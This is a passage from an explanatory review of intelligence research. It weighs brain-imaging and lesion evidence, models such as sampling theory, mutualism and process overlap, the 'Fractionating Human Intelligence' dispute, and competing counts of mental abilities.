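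Chen, De Beuckelaer and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct neural substrates of visuospatial and verbal-analytic reasoning*, gave the test to about 260 people and scanned their brains at rest. They calculated how closely activity at each point in the brain rose and fell with activity everywhere else. People who did better on the visuospatial items tended to have a visual cortex that was less connected to the rest of the brain. Those who did better on the verbal-analytic items tended to have a less connected area in the right frontal lobe and a more connected angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. The strongest of these correlations was −0.29, so no single region accounted for more than about 8% of the differences in scores.

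Scores on the two sets of items correlated at only 0.43. The researchers note that this leaves 82% of the variance in each set as a mixture of unique and random variation, and they hoped the unique part would reveal different mechanisms. But there may be very little unique variation. The sets were short and inconsistent, with reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements divides 0.43 by the square root of 0.35 × 0.48, which gives 1.05. This figure is too imprecise to take literally, as Spearman's 1.01 was, but it gives no reason to think the two sets measure different abilities.

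Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people solved the puzzles inside the scanner. Both kinds of item activated right frontal and parietal regions associated with holding information in mind, and the verbal-analytic items also activated regions in the left frontal lobe. That looks like a common system with some extra processing for verbal-analytic items. But those items take longer and are harder (people in Chen's own study solved 62% of them, compared with 81% of the visuospatial ones), so the extra activity may just reflect extra effort.

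Studies of brain lesions haven't settled the question either. Cipolotti and colleagues mention studies in which damage towards the back of the right hemisphere was associated with low scores on the non-verbal part of the Wechsler intelligence scale. But that part includes tests of both perception and reasoning, so we can't tell from a low total which ability the damage affected.

### Understanding other people

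At least one component of interpersonal intelligence has firmer support. This is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, which psychologists call "theory of mind". In a common test, someone finds something unexpected in a familiar container and has to say what a person who hasn't looked inside would expect to find there. To answer correctly, they must set aside what they know.

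Fedorenko and colleagues describe a theory-of-mind network that appears on scans as distinct from the language and multiple-demand networks. It responds when people reason about other minds, but not when they process language or do other demanding tasks. At least one patient who had lost grammar could still pass the container test, so people can understand beliefs without language.

This is not yet evidence for a separate emotional ability. Tests of emotional intelligence require people to judge feelings from photographed faces, which is a different skill from passing the container test. A man might work out that his colleague thinks the meeting starts at three but fail to notice that she is upset. To show that emotional ability has its own system, researchers would need to show that emotional ability and theory of mind can each stay intact when the other fails, and that both are separate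 from general reasoning.

### A network for difficult tasks

The multiple-demand network is the strongest neural evidence for a general ability. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues have argued that it underlies fluid intelligence. In healthy people, it becomes more active as tasks get harder, whether the tasks involve remembering locations, switching between rules or solving unfamiliar puzzles. But the extra activity might only reflect greater effort, so researchers also need to know what happens when the network is damaged.

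*The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) investigated this in 80 people with lasting brain lesions. Parts of the multiple-demand and language networks lie next to each other in the frontal lobe, and their exact positions vary from person to person, so the researchers mapped how likely each network was to occupy a given location. For the multiple-demand network, 63 healthy volunteers remembered either four or eight positions in a grid, and the researchers recorded where the harder version increased brain activity. For the language network, 220 volunteers read sentences and lists of made-up words.

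The researchers then placed each patient's lesion on both maps. If a lesion destroyed one cubic centimetre of tissue where 60% of the volunteers showed the multiple-demand response, that counted as 0.6 cubic centimetres of damage to that network. They added up these amounts over the whole lesion to estimate how much of each network the patient had lost.

They also needed to know how much intelligence each patient had lost, since a low score might reflect a lifelong weakness. They predicted each patient's original score from age and a reading test that estimates ability before the injury, then subtracted the predicted score from the patient's current score on two sets of puzzles.

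Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network lost more fluid intelligence (correlation −0.30), while damage to the language network was almost uncorrelated with the loss (0.04). When patients had to produce as many words as they could beginning with F, A and S, damage to the language network predicted poorer performance (−0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

This is a double dissociation across a whole group, and the researchers confirmed the result for fluid intelligence with different versions of the maps. But ordinary performance on the word task seems to depend on both a specialised ability and a general one. Patients who did better on the puzzles also produced more words (a correlation of 0.41), and the researchers removed this shared part of the scores before looking for effects of language damage. They had good reason to isolate the linguistic component,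 but doing so made a link with the multiple-demand network less likely to appear.

The correlation of −0.30 is also modest, since the estimated damage to the network accounts for only about 9% of the differences in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. Much of the rest may come from errors in the maps and tests, or from other parts of the brain. Woolgar and colleagues think that damage to white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions, probably matters too.

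*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) supports them on this point. Researchers measured g in 241 patients using a range of tasks. Low scores were associated with damage to a limited network of frontal and parietal areas, including the fibres that link them.

Cipolotti and colleagues disagree about the multiple-demand network. They gave a short form of Raven's matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal lesions did worse than the healthy group, and those with right frontal lesions did worst. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network affected scores.

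There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. First, of the patients with scans, 153 had some damage to the network and only 23 had none, so the comparison between the two groups was weak. Second, the researchers defined "extent" as the share of each lesion that fell inside the network. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network would score 100%, while a lesion of 60 cubic centimetres with 20 inside it would score 33%, despite destroying ten times as much of the network. Woolgar and colleagues had measured the amount destroyed, which is more relevant if losing tissue causes people to lose ability.

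The importance of the right frontal lobe in the larger study is still a problem for the idea that a single reasoning system spans both hemispheres. The same group had earlier found that right frontal damage impaired performance on Raven's matrices, while left frontal damage impaired performance on a verbal reasoning test. If this holds up, the brain regions used for fluid reasoning may depend partly on whether the problem consists of shapes or words.

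Both studies excluded people with obvious language impairments, so neither can show by itself that someone could lose most of the language network and still reason well. We have to rely on the individual cases of severe aphasia for that.

The multiple-demand network is general in that it serves many kinds of task, but it does not serve all of them. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, it does not respond to language or social reasoning, although other studies sometimes find it active when people process language. A count of the brain's systems should therefore include it alongside the specialised ones, which puts step 4 of the argument against general intelligence in serious doubt.

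### Areas that serve several functions

A more radical objection is that the brain has no specialised systems for abilities such as language. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has argued for neural reuse, the idea that evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses instead of building a separate one for each skill. Waterhouse reports that Anderson and his colleagues analysed more than 2,000 imaging studies and found that every part of the brain supported a variety of tasks, and that language, vision, emotion and mathematics had no separate locations.

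She concludes that there is no single language network. One of her examples is the inferior parietal lobe, which helps people retrieve verbs but also organise their actions and understand what others intend to do. Fedorenko and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion using many of the same kinds of experiment.

Different methods probably explain part of this disagreement. Many researchers average their scans across people and describe the results by anatomical area. But in the frontal lobe, language regions lie beside multiple-demand regions, and their positions differ from person to person. If one person's language region is in the same place as another person's multiple-demand region, the average will appear to show a single area that does both. Fedorenko's group avoids this by first locating the language network in each volunteer and then testing how it responds to other tasks.

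Fedorenko and colleagues have also published a reply to critics who hold that language is distributed widely across the brain, so the dispute continues. Still, Waterhouse's examples do not rule out a specialised network. A region as large as the inferior parietal lobe could contain several systems, so evidence that it serves both verbs and actions does not show that the same cells serve both.

Neural reuse could still be right about many abilities, and it fits well with the imaginary patients whose arithmetic and spelling shared area B. Two abilities might use different combinations of the same regions, so that brain damage could impair one and not the other even though neither has a region of its own. If so, abilities could be distinct without being modules, and the number of abilities would differ from the number of brain regions.

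### Does each of Gardner's intelligences have its own system?

Shearer (2018), in *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education*, thinks that different abilities depend on different parts of the brain. He runs a consultancy devoted to multiple intelligences and has developed a questionnaire for assessing them. He and his colleague Karanian had reviewed 318 neuroscience studies, matched the brain areas in them to the skills that make up each intelligence, and concluded that each of the eight intelligences had its own neural architecture. Shearer acknowledges that most experts probably do not share his interpretation.

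Waterhouse objects that the two reviewers did not adequately explain how they chose the 318 studies. There are many thousands of imaging studies, so someone who already has eight categories in mind could find plenty of results to put in each. She also notes that the brain regions they assigned to linguistic intelligence included the frontal, temporal, parietal and occipital cortex, the cingulate and insular cortex, the cerebellum and the structures beneath the cortex. These regions make up nearly the whole brain, so the list hardly distinguishes language from other abilities.

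Shearer's later summary is more selective, because it lists only the regions that the studies mentioned most often. But the broad regions still overlap heavily. Here is what he gives for the eight intelligences:

| Intelligence | Main brain regions |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | temporal, frontal, parietal |
| Logical-mathematical | frontal, parietal, temporal |
| Spatial | frontal, parietal, temporal, occipital |
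| Musical | frontal, temporal, subcortical, cerebellum |
| Kinesthetic | frontal, parietal, subcortical, cerebellum |
| Interpersonal | frontal, temporal, cingulate, parietal |
| Intrapersonal | frontal, cingulate, temporal, parietal, subcortical |
| Naturalist | temporal, subcortical |

Shearer lists the same three regions for linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, in a different order, although the language network and the areas for mathematics are among the best-separated systems in the brain. Shearer also lists smaller areas, which differ more clearly between the two. Linguistic intelligence has Broca's area, for example, while logical-mathematical intelligence has the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. But other intelligences share smaller areas, such as the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that Shearer lists under musical, kinesthetic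 and naturalist intelligence.

Even a perfectly distinct pattern of brain activity for each intelligence would not show that each is a basic kind of intelligence. Scans of people thinking about cooking, driving and gardening would probably show different patterns too, but few psychologists would conclude that gardening is a basic kind of intelligence. Shearer would need to show that tasks within one of Gardner's categories share more neural machinery than tasks from different categories, and that the eight categories fit the brain better than some other set.

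His choice of categories also hides the main evidence for a general system. He counts executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do, as part of intrapersonal intelligence. In a separate review of 48 studies of brain connections, which Waterhouse describes, he matched frontoparietal and executive control networks to logical-mathematical intelligence. Other neuroscientists associate these functions and areas with the multiple-demand network. In the same review, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence shared a single network, and naturalist intelligence was not among the seven he could match.

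Language has a well-documented brain network, and reasoning about other minds has a plausible one, so Waterhouse goes too far when she says that no neural correlates of the intelligences have been found. But these networks do not match Gardner's categories. Almost every speaker has a language network, whereas Gardner's linguistic intelligence is supposed to explain why some people are much better with words than others. Shearer lists leadership and social effectiveness under interpersonal intelligence, and those might require much more than the ability to work out what others believe.

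Gardner has been inconsistent about how much the brain evidence matters. Waterhouse quotes him as writing both that each intelligence involves processes "carried out by dedicated neural networks" and that he never claimed his theory was a neurological one. Researchers could test the first claim by scanning the same people while they did several tasks for each of the eight intelligences. Waterhouse searched two databases for such studies in January 2023 and found none.

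## If the brain has separate systems, why do abilities go together?

Abilities could go together for several reasons, most of which do not require a general ability. Separate systems might help one another develop. Nearly every test might use more than one system, or a few shared processes might limit performance on many kinds of tests. Some property of the whole brain might also make all its systems work better in some people than in others. The evidence so far does not rule out any of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

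### A summary or a cause

Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that psychologists could mean two things when they say that g "explains" the correlations between tests. Statistically, g does explain them, because if you know how strongly two tests correlate with g, you can estimate roughly how strongly they correlate with each other. A psychological explanation would have to identify the processes that make the scores go together.

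The question is whether g is more like a stock-market index or more like an interest rate. Analysts calculate an index from share prices, so it rises and falls with most shares but doesn't move them. A cut in interest rates can push most shares up at once. Stankov cites a study by Kievit and colleagues that tested this on brain measurements. They concluded that a general factor of the brain, or "neuro-g", was like the index, because the separate measurements determined it and it did not cause them.

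Even if g causes differences between people, it need not be a part of the brain. If a taxi firm buys poor fuel, its cars will accelerate and climb hills less well than other firms' cars. Fuel quality is then a single cause of both differences, although no car has a component for general performance.

### Many small elements

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern of correlations could arise without a general factor. In his model, the mind contains a very large number of small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test uses a random selection of them. A person's score on a test is the total strength of the bonds it uses. Two tests correlate because they share some bonds by chance.

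The size of the correlation follows from a short calculation. Let there be N elements, each with a variance of 1 across people. A test that uses a fraction *p* of them has a variance of *p*N, and a test that uses a fraction *q* has a variance of *q*N. On average the two selections have *pq*N elements in common, and this is their covariance, the amount of variation they share. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives the correlation:

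*pq*N / √(*p*N × *q*N) = √(*pq*)

If vocabulary uses 64% of the elements, arithmetic 49% and mental rotation 25%, we should expect correlations of 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.40 between vocabulary and rotation, and 0.35 between arithmetic and rotation. The one-factor model gave the same correlations for these tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, which are the square roots of the three fractions. Adding a fourth test doesn't tell the theories apart, because Spearman's model requires three products of correlations to be equal, and they are equal here too.

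In Thomson's theory, g is just the total of all a person's elements, and a test has a high loading on g if it uses many of them. This led the psychologist Cyril Burt to argue in 1940 that a huge pool of identical elements is mathematically the same as a single general factor. He was right about the correlations, but teaching or a stroke could change some elements and leave the rest alone, which would be impossible if there were only one thing to change.

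Random selection alone can't explain how tests correlate, because real tests form clusters. Kovacs and Conway give the example of vocabulary and reading comprehension, which correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation. Thomson's theory can allow for this if similar tests share more elements than they would by chance. Two tests that each use half the pool of elements will share a quarter of the pool by chance and correlate at 0.5. If they share 40% of the pool, they will correlate at 0.8.

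The theory works only if tests share some elements. If one test used only the language network and another used only a separate spatial system, they would share no elements and their scores would be unrelated. But few real tests use only one system. Even listing words that begin with F seems to depend on both the language network and the multiple-demand network.

### Abilities that help one another grow

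The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a theory in 2006 that works even if the systems have nothing in common. They call it mutualism, after the ecologists' term for species that benefit each other. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what the maths teacher says, for example, and a child who reasons well can guess the meanings of unfamiliar words. The equation for the growth of ability *i* is

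dx*ᵢ*/dt = a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*(1 − x*ᵢ*/K*ᵢ*) + a*ᵢ* Σ M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ*/K*ᵢ*

The left side is the speed at which the ability is growing. On the right, x*ᵢ* is its current level, a*ᵢ* is its natural rate of growth, and K*ᵢ* is the limit it would reach without help, which depends on a person's genes and circumstances. The first term on the right describes an ability growing alone, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches its limit. The second term adds the help from every other ability *j*, where M*ᵢⱼ* is the strength of that help and Σ means that we add up the contributions.

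Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when

x*ᵢ* = K*ᵢ* + Σ M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*

Suppose a child has limits of 10 for language and 6 for spatial ability, and each ability helps the other with a strength of 0.2. Language ends up at 11.7 and spatial ability at 8.3. Both exceed their original limits, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.3.

If the two limits vary equally across a large population and are unrelated, help of strength M in both directions will give the final abilities a correlation of 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.38 when M is 0.2. A strength of 0.15 would produce 0.29, the average correlation between tests in Carroll's data. If ten abilities all helped one another, a strength of about 0.06 would produce the same correlation. So fairly weak help can produce a realistic positive manifold from systems that start out independent.

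Mutualism fits some of the evidence about people who grew up without a full language. Some of them developed certain kinds of reasoning late, as we would expect if language helps reasoning develop. But missed instruction could also explain the delay.

Adults who lose language are harder for mutualism to explain. If the equation still applied to them, their reasoning would decline towards the limit it would have without help from language, yet some people with severe aphasia reason normally. A supporter of mutualism could answer that the equation describes childhood, and that a fully developed ability no longer needs the support. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test on patients.

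Competition for time is another difficulty for the theory. A teenager who practises the violin for four hours a day has less time for geometry. The theory can still hold if there are some harmful effects of this kind, as long as the helpful effects between abilities outweigh them.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway developed a third theory, process overlap theory, in 2016. In their view, a test requires both processes specific to its subject matter and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests of different abilities require different specific processes but many of the same executive ones.

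They also think that strength in one kind of process can't fully make up for weakness in the other. Someone with an excellent sense of space will still fail a rotation problem if she forgets which shape she is looking for. In a simplified version of the model, her chance of solving the problem is her chance of managing the executive part multiplied by her chance of managing the spatial part.

This makes executive processes a bottleneck. One person might manage the spatial part of a problem 90% of the time and another 60%. If both manage the executive part 90% of the time, they will solve 81% and 54% of the problems, a difference of 27 points. If both manage it only 30% of the time, they will solve 27% and 18%, a difference of 9 points. Weak executive processes hide differences in specific abilities, so the theory predicts that tests will correlate more strongly among people with low scores,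 a pattern Spearman had noticed long before.

Stankov reads process overlap theory as an argument that there is no g, because the theory treats g as a by-product of several executive processes that tests use in various combinations. But this view may differ little from the view that there is a general ability. The multiple-demand network is an obvious place to look for executive processes, and if they always became stronger or weaker together, there would be little point in treating them as separate.

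### The case for a common cause

g could still be a cause. A theory in which one property of the brain affects every ability is simpler than one with thousands of elements or dozens of helping effects, and it readily explains why three very different test batteries yielded almost identical general factors. Sampling theory can explain that too, as long as each battery draws on a wide range of elements.

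One candidate for such a property is the condition of the brain's white matter, its connecting fibres. *A comment on "Fractionating Intelligence" and the peer review process* (Haier, Karama and colleagues, 2014) cites a study by Penke and colleagues, which found that people with good white matter in one part of the brain tended to have good white matter elsewhere. This overall condition predicted intelligence, apparently because it affected how fast people processed information. Like the fuel in the taxis, good white matter could benefit every system even though each does a different job.

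Researchers can also use twins to estimate how far the same genetic differences influence two abilities, such as vocabulary and mental rotation. They compare one twin's vocabulary score with the other twin's rotation score. Suppose these scores correlate at 0.30 in identical pairs and 0.18 in fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, doubling the difference between the two correlations gives the genetic contribution, 0.24. So if vocabulary and rotation correlate at 0.40 in the population, shared genetic influences would account for more than half of that correlation.

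Twin studies have generally found that genetic influences on different mental abilities overlap considerably. This overlap fits the theory that genes affect some general property of the brain, but it also fits the other theories. In sampling theory, a gene that affects one element will affect every test that uses that element. In mutualism, a gene that directly improves only vocabulary will eventually improve reasoning too, because vocabulary helps reasoning grow. Stankov noted in 2017 that genetic studies had produced no breakthrough in identifying the genes responsible for g.

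Changing an ability would test these explanations better than measuring more correlations. Suppose a year of tutoring directly improves only children's vocabulary. If mutualism is right, their reasoning should gradually improve as well. If sampling theory is right, they should quickly do better on any test that uses the improved elements. If vocabulary and reasoning go together only because of white matter, reasoning shouldn't change, because the tutoring hasn't altered the white matter. Under process overlap theory, reasoning also shouldn't change unless the tutoring trains executive processes, so this experiment would not distinguish that theory from a common cause.

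### The dispute over "Fractionating Human Intelligence"

Some neuroscientists have tried to settle the question with brain scans. The best-known attempt, *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues, 2012), used scores from more than 44,000 people who took 12 tests online, and brain scans of 16 others doing the same tests.

The researchers looked within the multiple-demand regions for areas whose activity rose and fell together across tasks. They found two networks, one associated mainly with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and the other with reasoning. They then compared how strongly each task activated each network with how strongly its online scores loaded on separate factors. The two sets of figures matched better than in any of 1,000 comparisons with shuffled data. Hampshire and his colleagues concluded that intelligence consists of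 several components, with little evidence for a general factor above them.

Their university announced that the research had debunked "the IQ myth", and co-author Adrian Owen told a newspaper that the whole concept of IQ was a myth. Haier and colleagues objected that nobody claims an IQ score measures all of human intelligence. The journal *Neuron* had invited Haier to write an introduction to the paper, but he and four colleagues sent a critique, which the editors decided not to publish.

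Their main objection was that Hampshire's group had found a strong general factor in the brain data and then chosen a method that replaced it with independent ones. The same correlations can support both descriptions. Here is an invented example with several memory tests and several reasoning tests:

| | General factor | Memory-versus-reasoning factor | Memory factor | Reasoning factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
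| Each memory test | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Each reasoning test | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The first two columns of figures give one description and the last two give another. To find the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For a memory test and a reasoning test, the first description gives 0.60 × 0.60 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.27. The second gives 0.64 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.64, which is also 0.27. Two memory tests correlate at 0.45 on either description. So the independence of the memory and reasoning factors comes from the choice of description, and can't by itself be evidence against g.

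The example also supports Hampshire's side in one respect. Memory and reasoning are unrelated in the second description, yet all the tests correlate positively because each uses some of both. Hampshire and his colleagues call this "task mixing". If tasks mix separate abilities this way, a general factor will appear even if no general ability exists.

Hampshire and Owen (2014), in *RE: Comment about 'Fractionating Human Intelligence'*, replied that brain scans contain information that test scores lack. Researchers don't have to choose between factor descriptions to compare each brain region's activity during a task with its activity at rest. When Hampshire and Owen made this comparison, activity in a region near the right anterior insula had a correlation of 0.91 with activity in the matching region on the left, but only 0.06 with activity in a region of the right inferior frontal sulcus,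 which belonged to the other network. Some tasks strongly activated one network and hardly affected the other.

That is good evidence that there are two networks. Hampshire and Owen also argued that the general factor in their brain data was a poor candidate for a "neuro-g", because its correlation with the general factor in the test scores was only 0.17. This is much weaker evidence, since the correlation is based on just 12 tasks and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.68.

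Haier and colleagues also complained that the paper gave no ages, sexes or range of test scores for the 16 people in the scanner, and that three of them did not fit the two-network model. Hampshire and Owen answered that the extra components in those three were almost certainly noise, for example from head movements, and that each task produced a very similar pattern of activation from person to person.

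A more serious problem is that the scans compared tasks, while g is about differences between people. Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014), in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*, made this point with an analogy to exercise, according to Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues (2014), in *Brief response to Ashton and colleagues regarding Fractionating Human Intelligence*. Different exercises use different mixtures of muscles. Measuring a few people could show that rowing uses the back and cycling uses the legs, which are clearly separate muscle groups. But people with strong backs may still tend to have strong legs, because they eat well, train often or have more testosterone. Similarly, two brain networks can be active in different tasks even if people in whom one is efficient usually have an efficient version of the other.

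Hampshire's group replied that they had never assumed the networks' capacities were unrelated. They had designed their analysis to estimate how strongly the capacities were related, and called any common influence a "diffuse factor". Hampshire and Owen agreed with Haier that having two networks does not logically rule out a single g. But they argued that if diffuse factors produced all the differences between people, the pattern in the test scores would not have matched the pattern in the brain.

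This reply rules out the theory that g is the only thing that varies, but hardly anyone holds that theory. Even Spearman thought each test also depended on something specific to it. The 2012 study makes it plausible that task mixing accounts for some of the positive manifold. It does not show that task mixing accounts for all of it, let alone that IQ is a myth.

### Telling tasks apart

Hampshire later helped run a larger study that tested a modern version of Thomson's theory. In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* (2021), Soreq, Violante and colleagues propose that Thomson's elements are connections between brain regions. Each task produces its own temporary pattern of connections, and scores on two tasks correlate to the extent that their patterns overlap.

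Researchers scanned 60 young adults doing 12 tasks, with three one-minute blocks of each. They trained a computer program to recognise the tasks from the scans of three-quarters of the participants, then tested it on the rest. It identified the task correctly about 49% of the time from activity alone, 69% from connections alone and 74% from both, compared with 8.3% for guessing. When it used only regions that were active in all 12 tasks, it was still correct 52% of the time. So the regions that look most general don't do the same thing in every task.

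These figures may partly reflect the experiment's design. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with a separate scanning run for each, so the program could have learned how people's brains change over an hour in a scanner. It was also good at recognising how participants had to respond, for example by making one choice or a sequence of movements.

Another result matters more for Thomson's theory and does not depend on the program. The researchers used the earlier online scores to measure how similar each pair of tasks was in its loadings on three factors. More similar pairs tended to activate more of the same brain areas, with a correlation of 0.63 across the 66 pairs, which helps to explain why some tests form clusters. The overlap was also large for every pair, as sampling theory requires if all tests are to correlate positively. On a scale from 0 (no shared area) to 1 (identical areas),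 no pair scored below 0.7.

But the researchers calculated this overlap from maps averaged over all the participants, which can exaggerate it. Even real overlap in activity would not prove that the shared areas are why people who do well on one task do well on another. Similar tasks could use similar parts of the brain even if white matter caused the general factor.

Soreq and colleagues did find one link with differences between people. The program recognised tasks more easily from the connections of people who did better on the tests, with a correlation of 0.39 excluding two outliers. The researchers suggest that more able people form patterns that suit each task more closely. These patterns would overlap less, which could explain why g accounts for less of the variance among high scorers. Process overlap theory explains g's smaller share by bottlenecks, so the smaller share doesn't show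 which explanation is right.

### Predicting intelligence from connections

Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing explanation over performance*, studied a much larger sample of 806 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. They divided the surface of the brain into 100 regions and measured how closely activity in each region followed activity in every other, both at rest and during seven tasks. This gave them 4,950 connections per person in each condition. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict scores for general, crystallised and fluid intelligence from these connections.

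In the main group of 610 people, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.31 for general, 0.27 for crystallised and 0.20 for fluid intelligence. The predictions accounted for about 10%, 7% and 4% of the variation in scores. The models' predictions were substantially worse for 322 people from another project, although the same parts of the brain tended to be the most useful for prediction.

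The models may have predicted g best because the researchers measured it better, so this result doesn't show that g is more real in the brain than the abilities below it. The researchers estimated g from 12 tests and crystallised intelligence from only two, and better measurements are usually easier to predict. They acknowledge that poor measurement might also explain the low figure for fluid intelligence, although they combined seven tests to reduce this problem.

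The study is more informative about where the relevant connections are. Thiele and colleagues grouped the regions into seven large networks and found that leaving out any one of them did not make the predictions significantly worse. For most of the tasks, predictions from a single network involved in attention or control could be about as good as those from the whole brain. The connections between multiple-demand regions often gave better predictions than the same number of connections between randomly chosen regions, but worse predictions than the whole brain.

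Information about intelligence seems to be spread widely through the brain, with a lot of repetition. The researchers conclude that intelligence emerges from properties of the whole brain, not from isolated regions or a single network. This is evidence against a "g module" as the only source of general ability, but not against a common cause, because something like the condition of the white matter would also affect connections all over the brain.

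The researchers also selected the 1,000 connections, out of 4,950, that contributed most to each prediction. The selections for crystallised and fluid intelligence shared 28% of their connections, not much more than the 20% or so expected by chance. This small overlap is weak evidence that the two abilities rest on different systems, because the selections for different tasks shared only 19% to 27% even when the models were predicting the same kind of intelligence. The connections carry so much repeated information that a model can reach a similar prediction from many different sets of them, so a list of the most useful ones is not a reliable map of an ability.

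### One score from several systems

Separate systems and a general factor are compatible. The language network is about as distinct as any system in the brain, yet vocabulary scores correlate with mental rotation scores. Each of the four explanations allows both facts to be true, so the absence of a general factor doesn't follow from separate systems, contrary to step 4 of the argument against general intelligence.

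If "general intelligence" means a single cause, step 4 could still be correct. Its supporters would need evidence that the common influence on different abilities is small or absent, and a list of specialised brain systems is not such evidence.

The blogger Neuroskeptic, writing for Discover about the 2012 study, thought the question might hardly matter. If every task requires both memory and reasoning, their sum is in effect a g score, because it affects performance on everything. He compared this with basketball, where players need to be both tall and agile. We could measure people's aptitude for basketball even though it isn't really one thing.

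He is right if the goal is to predict who will play well. A coach who wants to improve the team, though, has to know what the score consists of, because she can train her players to be more agile but can't make them taller.

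## How many kinds are there, and is the list closed?

Nobody has established how many kinds of ability people have. Published counts range from 2 to 180, largely because theorists have counted different things. The list does not seem closed. People who learn to read develop a specialised brain area for it, although writing is much too recent for that area to have evolved for reading.

### What the theorists counted

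Like Thurstone and Carroll, the psychologists Philip Vernon and J. P. Guilford worked mainly from test scores. Elizabeth Spelke studies what babies understand about the world. Their counts and those of the theorists already discussed are as follows.

| Theorist or theory | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon | 2 main groups | Large clusters of tests just below g |
| Thurstone | 7 | Factors that describe scores on several dozen tests |
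| Gardner | 7, later 8 | Capacities that cultures value and that satisfy enough of his eight signs |
| Guilford | 120, later 150 and 180 | Combinations of a mental operation, a content and a product |
| Carroll | 8 broad, over 70 narrow | Factors at two levels below g |
| CHC theory | 8 to 20 broad, over 80 or over 100 narrow | The same two levels, with later additions |
| Spelke | 4 or 5, later 6 | Systems of knowledge that infants have before anyone teaches them |

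Thurstone's seven are the six abilities he considered clearly established in Chicago, plus perceptual speed, which is quickness at spotting details.

Vernon's two groups are compatible with Thurstone's seven because they classify abilities at different levels of generality. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, describes Vernon's theory as a hierarchy with g at the top. The two groups are below g, one verbal and educational, the other practical, mechanical and spatial. Smaller factors, such as number and manual ability, are below those groups.

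Psychologists can still disagree about where to put the main divisions. Johnson and Bouchard compared three models using the scores of twins and their relatives on 42 tests, and Vernon's fitted significantly better than Carroll's or the Cattell-Horn model. They then revised Vernon's model to have three main groups of abilities: verbal, perceptual and image rotation. If they are right, the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability, from which CHC theory grew, is not the best way to divide the scores.

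Guilford got his 120 abilities by multiplying five operations the mind performs (such as remembering or evaluating), four contents it works on (such as shapes or meanings) and six products, or forms the result can take (such as a single idea or a relation). For example, listing things that are both white and edible combines the operation of producing many answers with meanings as the content and single ideas as the product. He later separated visual from auditory content, which raised the total to 150, and split memory into two operations, which raised it to 180. These totals count possible combinations, which may not all be distinct abilities.

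Guilford collected test data for many of his combinations. But in 1973 Horn and a colleague showed that Guilford's way of fitting factors to a theory supported randomly generated theories about equally well.

Recent papers give different counts of the abilities in CHC theory. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes a typical version with about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* gives nine broad abilities and over 100 narrow ones, and *Giftedness* gives 16 broad abilities. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a version with 17, three of them unconfirmed, and reports that leading experts would accept perhaps as many as 20.

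The list has grown partly because researchers have split old entries. Learning efficiency and retrieval fluency (how easily people bring things to mind) used to be a single broad ability. Researchers have also promoted working memory from a narrow ability to a broad one. There is no official list to check these changes against. McGrew explains that Richard Woodcock, an author of intelligence tests, arranged the joint name in 1999 for the convenience of test developers. Horn and Carroll both came to dislike the name because it suggested that they agreed, and McGrew recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

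The list is still growing. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the correlations among broad intelligences*, describe a "proliferation" of candidates for new broad abilities. They combined results from 60 articles and found that the average correlation between broad abilities was between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the estimation method. They suggest using such correlations to evaluate candidates. A candidate that correlated almost perfectly with an existing ability would presumably be redundant, and one that correlated with none of them might not belong on the list. By that standard, independence from the other abilities would count against musical ability, whereas Gardner treats it as a qualification.

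### How many factors can a set of tests support?

Factor analysis can't find an ability that none of the tests measures, and a small set of tests can't support many factors. The second limit comes from comparing how many numbers the model must explain with how many it must estimate. With *p* tests, there are *p* variances and *p*(*p* − 1)/2 correlations to explain, which makes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 numbers in all. A model with *q* factors has *pq* loadings and *p* specific variances, but *q*(*q* − 1)/2 of these parameters are redundant because researchers can rotate the factors, like the grid on a map, without changing the correlations that the model predicts.

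If the model has more free numbers than the data, many different versions of it will fit equally well. To avoid this, the number of factors must satisfy

*q* ≤ (2*p* + 1 − √(8*p* + 1)) / 2

Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, call this limit the Ledermann bound.

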